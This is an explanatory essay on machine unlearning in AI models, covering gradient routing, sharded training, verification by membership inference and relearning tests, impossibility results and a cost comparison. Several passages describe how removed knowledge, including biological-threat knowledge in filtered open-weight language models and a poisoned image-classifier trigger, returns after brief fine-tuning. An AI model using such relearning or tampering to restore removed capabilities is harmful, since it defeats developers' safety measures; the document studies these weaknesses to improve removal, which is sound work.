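The choice depends partly on what is being removed. Absorption helps when a developer wants to remove a topic, because what the model learned from the unlabelled virology papers should go too, but it can remove too much when a newspaper withdraws its archive. The newspaper's reserved neurons may have learned an election result first and kept the rest of the model from learning it from other newspapers. A model retrained without the archive would have learned the result from those other newspapers, but the ablated model might have lost it.

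### When groups overlap

Clustered gradient routing extends the idea from one topic to the whole training set. In *Learn to be Unlearned* (ICLR workshop, 2026), the developer clusters the data by meaning and splits the model's parameters into separate blocks. A small router uses a document's cluster to choose which block receives most of the document's update. All the blocks still contribute to every prediction. To remove a document, the developer freezes the router and applies an ordinary unlearning method only to the block that learned from that document's cluster.

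On the TOFU and MUSE unlearning tests, models trained this way kept more of their general ability than the baselines did, with similar forgetting and privacy risk. Changing a single block roughly matched the forgetting of methods without this restriction, so that block must have held much of what those tests measure.

This is little evidence of what happens when clusters overlap. TOFU consists of questions about invented authors, and facts about one author should not appear in another cluster. Real documents divide less cleanly. An article about a hospital's vaccination campaign could fall in a cluster on medicine or one on local politics, with other articles about the campaign in the other. Two blocks would then learn the same facts, and unlearning in one would leave them in the other. Alternatively, one block might absorb the facts from both clusters, and unlearning would remove facts learned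 from the retained articles. *Learn to be Unlearned* reports no test in which the overlap varies. A developer could run one by copying some facts into documents from a second cluster and checking whether they survive unlearning when they should.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) tested overlap directly in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They argue that completely isolating sources prevents a model from learning across them, and is impractical with millions of sources because each needs its own parameters. Their method, NULLs, gives each layer 500 "backbone" neurons, which every document uses, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each document uses 100 of the sink neurons, chosen by a random number generator seeded with the name of its source. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and treated each of its six million articles as a separate source.

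NULLs doesn't mask gradients, so both the backbone and an article's sinks learn from the article. A fact that appears in only one article ends up mainly in its sinks. Updates from all the other articles interfere with the backbone's learning of the fact, but each sink neuron trains on only about one article in 80. The sinks therefore learn the fact sooner, and once the model predicts it well, the backbone gets little further gradient from it. When a fact appears in many articles with different sinks, the backbone keeps getting updates from it and learns it.

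To test removal, the researchers replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar other article. For facts found only in the removed article, the model mostly stopped ranking the right answer above plausible wrong ones. It retained facts that other articles also contained. Both results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged shared facts about as fast as they removed facts found only in the article. NULLs matched a standard model on general language tests.

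This is the best evidence that a model can keep what overlapping sources share and lose what only one of them contributed. But the comparison switches sinks on or off without changing the weights, so anyone with the weights and an article's title could turn its sinks back on. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a developer can also permanently set the weights of those sinks to zero. However, each neuron serves about 75,000 articles, and if each article has 100 random sinks, zeroing one article's sinks would take at least one from about seven in ten of the others. One removal would hardly affect them, but a few hundred scattered removals would zero most of the pool. If publishers are the ones likely to withdraw, giving each publisher one set of sinks would be safer.

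### What forced separation costs

The main objection to all these methods is that a model learns well partly because its subjects share parameters. A paper on how a virus enters a cell, for example, also teaches the model about proteins, membranes and laboratory methods. If the developer routes the paper to reserved parameters, that general biology goes there too and is lost when the developer deletes them. As with discarding a virology shard, deleting them may also leave much of the virology behind, because the rest of the model may have learned it from general biology texts.

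The evidence supports the objection. In the Wikipedia experiment, SGTM left the neighbouring sciences at 62% on the computation scale. Even before ablation, the model reached only about 15% on biology, because one attention head and 64 neurons per layer had to learn the subject almost alone. Such a model would be little use to a biologist with permission to use the full version.

Roland and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly by varying how often the shared network learns from specialist text. They trained a model with 26 million parameters on children's stories covering 48 topics, four of which they could remove. The table gives results for the two extremes on the same scale as before.

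| Specialist text that also trains the shared network | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after brief fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 69% | 78% |
| All | 97% | 104% | 89% | 97% |

Sharing everything made the model better at all the stories, including those on the topics meant to be removed, while sharing nothing made it worse at all of them. Even with nothing shared, it did as well on the removed topics as an ordinary model 69% of the way through training, because children's stories have most of their language in common whatever their topic.

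Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it, but argue that routing can make the trade-off more efficient. Filtering out only the documents about biological weapons may leave enough general biology for a model to work out the rest, while filtering out all of biology would make the model useless to doctors. With routing, the developer can instead localise a narrow part of the subject, let absorption collect related material, and keep everything else.

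Partial sharing gives some support to this reply. Shilov and colleagues tried a version of SGTM that had more reserved neurons and let labelled articles also update the word embeddings and some of the weights in each layer. Before ablation, its biology score was 70% on the computation scale, up from 15%, and its general knowledge was about as good as the ordinary model's. After ablation, its biology score fell to 12%, compared with 5% for a filtered model. This seems a much better trade-off for a developer who wants both versions of the model, though it leaves more biology in the restricted one. Roland and colleagues likewise recommend letting 30–50% of specialist text train the shared network.

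Scale may also weaken the objection. If larger models learn more that is specific to each subject, as the GRAM results suggest, less of their virology will come from general text. But Roland and colleagues measured side effects with a single score for all general text, 83% of which came from web pages, so damage to immunology or cell biology would hardly change it. Shilov and colleagues scored the neighbouring subjects separately and found large damage, though their model had only 254 million parameters.

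## Checking a removal and deciding when to retrain in full

After deleting reserved parameters, a developer can only test whether the topic is gone, because the method gives no proof. Retraining a shard does give a proof, but only for data that the developer kept separate, so tests are still useful for finding copies and mistakes. The table lists what each design guarantees if the developer follows the procedure correctly, and what still needs testing.

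| Design | Guaranteed by construction | Needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Shards | Same distribution as retraining, unless people choose deletions after seeing the model | Copies in other shards; accuracy on small groups after the removal |
| Graph shards | The retrained constituents never use the deleted node, but the old partition stays | Whether the partition, invented neighbours or remaining links reveal the node |
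| Separately trained experts | Deleting an expert matches training without its owner, unless the developer has trained the joined model further | Copies in the public data; abilities that only this owner supplied |
| Jointly trained experts | Nothing | Whether the data still has influence; damage to other subjects |
| Reserved parameters | With strict masking, labelled documents never directly change the shared parameters | Leakage from unlabelled documents; relearning; damage to neighbouring subjects |

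For shards and separate experts, the best evidence of removal is a log of which records trained each part and which checkpoints the developer discarded. An auditor can pick one removal and repeat it. If training is repeatable bit for bit, the auditor's weights should be identical to the developer's.

### Comparison with a retrained model

The most direct test of a removal is to train another model without the forget set and check whether it behaves like the model being tested. Two training runs on the same data differ, so *Forgetting by Rewriting* retrains several models with different random seeds and measures the range of their scores.

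The right score on a test for traces of removed data is often not zero. One experiment compared 14 methods of making a small network forget the handwritten digit 3 with five networks retrained without any 3s. A network trained without 3s can still partly separate them from other digits in its internal activity, because 3s resemble the digits it was trained on. A method that scores below the range of the retrained networks has erased more than retraining would, and an observer could detect that too.

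This test requires the full training run that the developer wanted to avoid. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning" and acknowledges that nobody can retrain a frontier model for every test. It says developers should name and justify the substitute they compare against, or claim a weaker goal such as not disclosing the content. The developer of a partitioned system could rehearse one removal on a small copy before launch, since every later removal follows the same procedure.

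### Why output scores cannot prove forgetting

*Forgetting by Rewriting*, a preprint dated 1 December 2026, also proves that no test of a model's outputs can show that data is gone. Given any model g that passes the test, such as a properly retrained one, someone can add all the original model's internal features to g's hidden layer and connect them to the output with zero weights. The enlarged model gives the same output as g for every input, so it scores the same on accuracy, membership inference and similarity to a retrained model. But anyone with the weights can read the original features and recover what the original model had learned.

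The proof assumes almost nothing about the data or the training, but it shows only that such a model can exist. Experiments are needed to find out how often unlearning produces one. In the test with the digit 3, nearly all the methods reduced accuracy on 3s to 0.6% or less, including one that deleted the output for "3" and left the hidden layers untouched. But none of the approximate methods stayed within the retrained range on every internal test. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports the same pattern in other classifiers, where accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero but a simple classifier could still recognise the class from the model's internal activity.

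Leftover features matter most when people can download or fine-tune the model, because features disconnected from the output don't affect its answers. Internal tests can't prove removal either, since the information could be in a layer or form that the test doesn't cover. The proof doesn't undermine exact unlearning by shards, which relies on how the developer computed the model.

A provider might still offer an output score as evidence. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose one for language models:

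G = average over the answer's tokens of (log p_original − log p_unlearned)

Here p_original and p_unlearned are the probabilities that the two models give each token. If the original model gives every token a probability of 0.5 and the unlearned model gives 0.05, G is about 2.3. The provider shows that G is large for the deleted data and close to zero for the rest. None of the eleven unlearning methods tested did well on all four of this measure, forgetting, general ability and resistance to leakage.

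Their remedy is to train the model until G reaches 6 on the forget set, which makes each deleted token about 400 times less likely on average. The deployed system then drafts answers with the original model and rejects drafts with a large gap. This improved the scores of all eleven methods on average, but the system still runs a model trained on the deleted data, so the scores would give someone who asked for removal convincing evidence that it had happened when it had not.

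### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, the attacker guesses whether a record was in the training data, usually from how well the model predicts that record. In the strong version, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test how well membership inference works. When they trained the models in the usual way, with one pass over the data, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553, barely better than guessing. Training a 44-million-parameter model for two passes on half the data, instead of one pass on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620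 to 0.744.

A low attack score after a removal is weak evidence that the removal worked, because the attack might have failed before the removal too. The developer should report the scores from before and after. They could also plant invented records in the training data, repeating each one several times so that the attack can detect it, and then remove them as a rehearsal.

A high attack score doesn't always mean that the removal failed. *Forgetting by Rewriting* exactly deleted a random tenth of the data from deliberately overfitted small models. An attacker with only the new model did no better than chance. An attacker who also had the old model identified the deleted records with an AUC of 0.953 for batches of 250 and 0.9998 for single deletions. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) also found that comparing image classifiers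 from before and after full retraining exposes the deleted records. A test of removal should therefore use only the new model. A developer who publishes every version of a model should warn people that withdrawing their data may reveal that the model was once trained on it.

### Relearning speed

The relearning test fine-tunes the model on some of the removed data and measures how quickly the lost ability returns. The test needs a control model that never trained on that data, because any model learns something from new examples.

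*Forgetting by Rewriting* shows how much the test can reveal. Poisoning 1% of a set of images let a hidden trigger make a classifier give the wrong label. Editing the last layer reduced the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. A single training step on 120 clean images and eight poisoned ones raised the rate back to between 76% and 100%, while a classifier that had never seen the trigger stayed at 1–2%. Language models behave similarly. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set often restores much of the rest. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model treated with a method designed to resist relearning still went from 15% to 58% on a measure of remaining knowledge.

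A model can also seem to resist relearning because unlearning has damaged its general ability. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. Two versions that had kept their general ability regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten questions, while versions that had lost it regained little.

Models that know the same things can also relearn at different speeds. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of such text. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, rewrote these models' weights in forms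 that give the same outputs but respond differently to further training. After 293 updates, the filtered model's accuracy on the fine-tuning questions was 58.5% in its released form and 69.3% in a rewritten form, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model in its released form.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to relearning, which goes further than their evidence. On questions outside the fine-tuning set, the rewritten filtered model still trailed, at 54% against 60%, although with three runs each the gap could be chance. Their test was also far shorter than 10,000 steps. Their test does show that a single relearning recipe can mislead, so a developer should try several and report the fastest recovery.

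### What the impossibility results assume

Two recent results explain why unlearning data from a finished model is unreliable. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained in stages, as language models are. It considers unlearning methods that use only gradients from the forget set, without information about the order of the stages.

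Suppose two linear regressions trained on the same datasets in opposite orders, so their weights differ slightly. The developer unlearns by gradient ascent on the forget set. For squared error, the difference between the two models after t steps is

Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ_0

where Δ_0 is the difference at the start and M depends on the forget set and the step size. If the models differ by 0.1 in a direction where M equals 0.2, they differ by 0.1 × 1.2²⁰ ≈ 3.8 after 20 steps. They can't both be close to one retrained model.

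Even if each order of training has its own retrained model as its target, at least one model must miss its target after enough steps, because the distance between the two targets is fixed while Δ_t keeps growing. The theorem proves much less over a few steps.

Yu and colleagues therefore also tested language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning each on the same four datasets in four different orders. After the same unlearning procedure, the change in accuracy on school maths problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Forgetting was usually slowest when the models had been fine-tuned on the forget set last.

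Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, consider any removal method that gets only the finished model and the forget set. Their simplest case is a rule that stores the smallest positive example it has seen. The datasets {3, 5, 9} and {3, 8, 9} both produce a model that stores 3. If someone withdraws the 3, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second, and nothing in the model indicates which is right. To handle up to m deletions, this kind of model has to store on the order of m times as much information about its data as it would after ordinary training.

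Neither result applies to a developer who stores the retained data and retrains the affected shards. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that prepare for removal during training, and the stored data and checkpoints contain the information that Radić and colleagues show to be necessary.

### Knowledge that the remaining data implies

Suppose a newspaper withdraws an archive containing the only article that names the winner of a local prize. Other documents say the youngest entrant won, and another lists the entrants' ages. A model retrained exactly without the archive might still infer who won.

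There is some evidence that this happens. TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, compares unlearning methods with a model fine-tuned without the forget set. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a considerable share of this model's answers still contained the supposedly removed knowledge, sometimes when the answer was hard to guess. The paper suggests that the remaining authors resemble the removed ones closely enough for the model to infer the answers.

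Models can also combine clues from separate documents. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises experiments in which fine-tuned models identified a concept from scattered examples, none of which was enough on its own. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o learned facts about invented chatbots and then inferred which of them had written the examples in its later training data. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed. This compares only two models, but if larger models infer more, exact removal will conceal less of the removed information as models improve.

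*DUSK* (2025), a benchmark for this problem, notes that the retained data often also contains the fact explicitly. In the poisoned-image experiment, the defender knew only a tenth of the poisoned images. Retraining without them left the trigger working 76–100% of the time, because the model still learned it from the other nine tenths.

Asking to remove more data helps only if the developer can find the right documents. *Confess What You Know* (2026) tested gradient ascent with forget sets that didn't match what the model had memorised. Incomplete sets left memorised data in the model, and sets that included text the model had never seen badly damaged its general ability. Sharding avoids the second problem because a request to delete a record that isn't in the training data requires no retraining.

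### Filtering, full retraining and approximate unlearning

Developers can keep some data out of the model from the start by filtering it before training. This is already common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, personal information and harmful text. Filtering takes little computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, a keyword list flagged suspicious documents and a small classifier reviewed some of them, using 0.83% of the computation of the training run. The stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in the final phase. The researchers saw no loss of general ability.

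Finer filters discard less of the useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping biology. Removing individual medical tokens left their largest model only as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents left it as good as one trained with about a 30th. Compared with a model treated with the unlearning method RMU, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to relearn medicine, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many.

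Filtering has drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt. Discarding text may also become a greater loss as good data runs short. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filters for quality and found that with enough computation, models trained on unfiltered web text catch up with those trained on filtered text. The main drawback is that a filter can act only on data the developer knows to be unwanted before training, so if someone withdraws their data a year later, the developer needs one of the other methods.

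Full retraining gives an exact result for any deletion request, keeps the accuracy of a single model and works even when people choose deletions after seeing the model, provided the developer also redoes every later stage of training. Each batch of deletions requires a complete run, but partitioned training may not be much faster. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, SISA was 4 to 14 times faster than full retraining on 45,000 images with frozen features, while subtracting the deleted records' contributions was at least 50 times faster. A developer with shards should retrain in full when a copy of a deleted record turns up in the base model or when a batch affects nearly every shard.

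Approximate unlearning usually takes the least compute but has the weakest evidence behind it. Zhang and colleagues made an image classifier forget a class, then tested whether small changes to its weights could recover it. Of the approximate methods tested, only fine-tuning on the retained data behaved like retraining. Approximate methods make sense as a stopgap until the next full retraining, or where the developer has promised only that the model won't reproduce certain content.

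### A worked decision

Suppose a company trains a photo classifier on its users' pictures, divided into 20 equal shards, with each user's photos kept in a single shard. Sixty users withdraw each year, and the company has promised to remove their data within a month, so it handles requests in monthly batches of five. A full training run costs $50,000. Answering a year's queries costs $5,000 with one model and $100,000 with 20 constituent models. Sharding lowers accuracy by two percentage points, and the company values each point at $20,000 a year.

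With full retraining, the company pays for 12 runs and one model's queries, or $605,000 a year. With shards, each batch of five requests requires retraining on 22.6% of the data on average, which comes to about $136,000 over 12 months. Adding the queries and the lost accuracy gives $276,000, less than half as much. (The initial training run costs the same either way.)

In general, partitioning is cheaper when

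nT(1 − 1/S)^(R/n) > (S − 1)q + aL

where T is the cost of a full run, n the number of batches a year, R the number of removals a year and S the number of shards. On the right, q is the yearly cost of answering queries with one model, L the number of accuracy points lost and a the yearly value of a point. The left side is the retraining that shards avoid, $464,000 here, and the right side is what they cost, $135,000.

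The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Full retraining | Shards |
|---|---|---|
| None | $605,000 | $276,000 |
| Sharding loses 19 points, about as much as on ImageNet | $605,000 | $616,000 |
| Queries cost five times as much | $625,000 | $676,000 |
| Ten times as many users withdraw | $605,000 | $694,000 |
| The company removes data every three months | $205,000 | $247,000 |
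| The company removes data once a year | $55,000 | $188,000 |

Each of these changes reverses the answer, but some are much more likely than others. A loss of 19 points would show up in a pilot. A tenfold rise in withdrawals is more plausible than it looks, because the same 60 users would have that effect if each had ten photos scattered at random over the shards.

The deadline is the first assumption to check. At these prices, the two options cost about the same at five batches a year, so a company that may wait three months should retrain in full. The deadline doesn't matter if the company already trains a new model every month to include recent photos, because it can leave out the withdrawn ones at almost no extra cost. Shards would then only make the model less accurate and more expensive to run.
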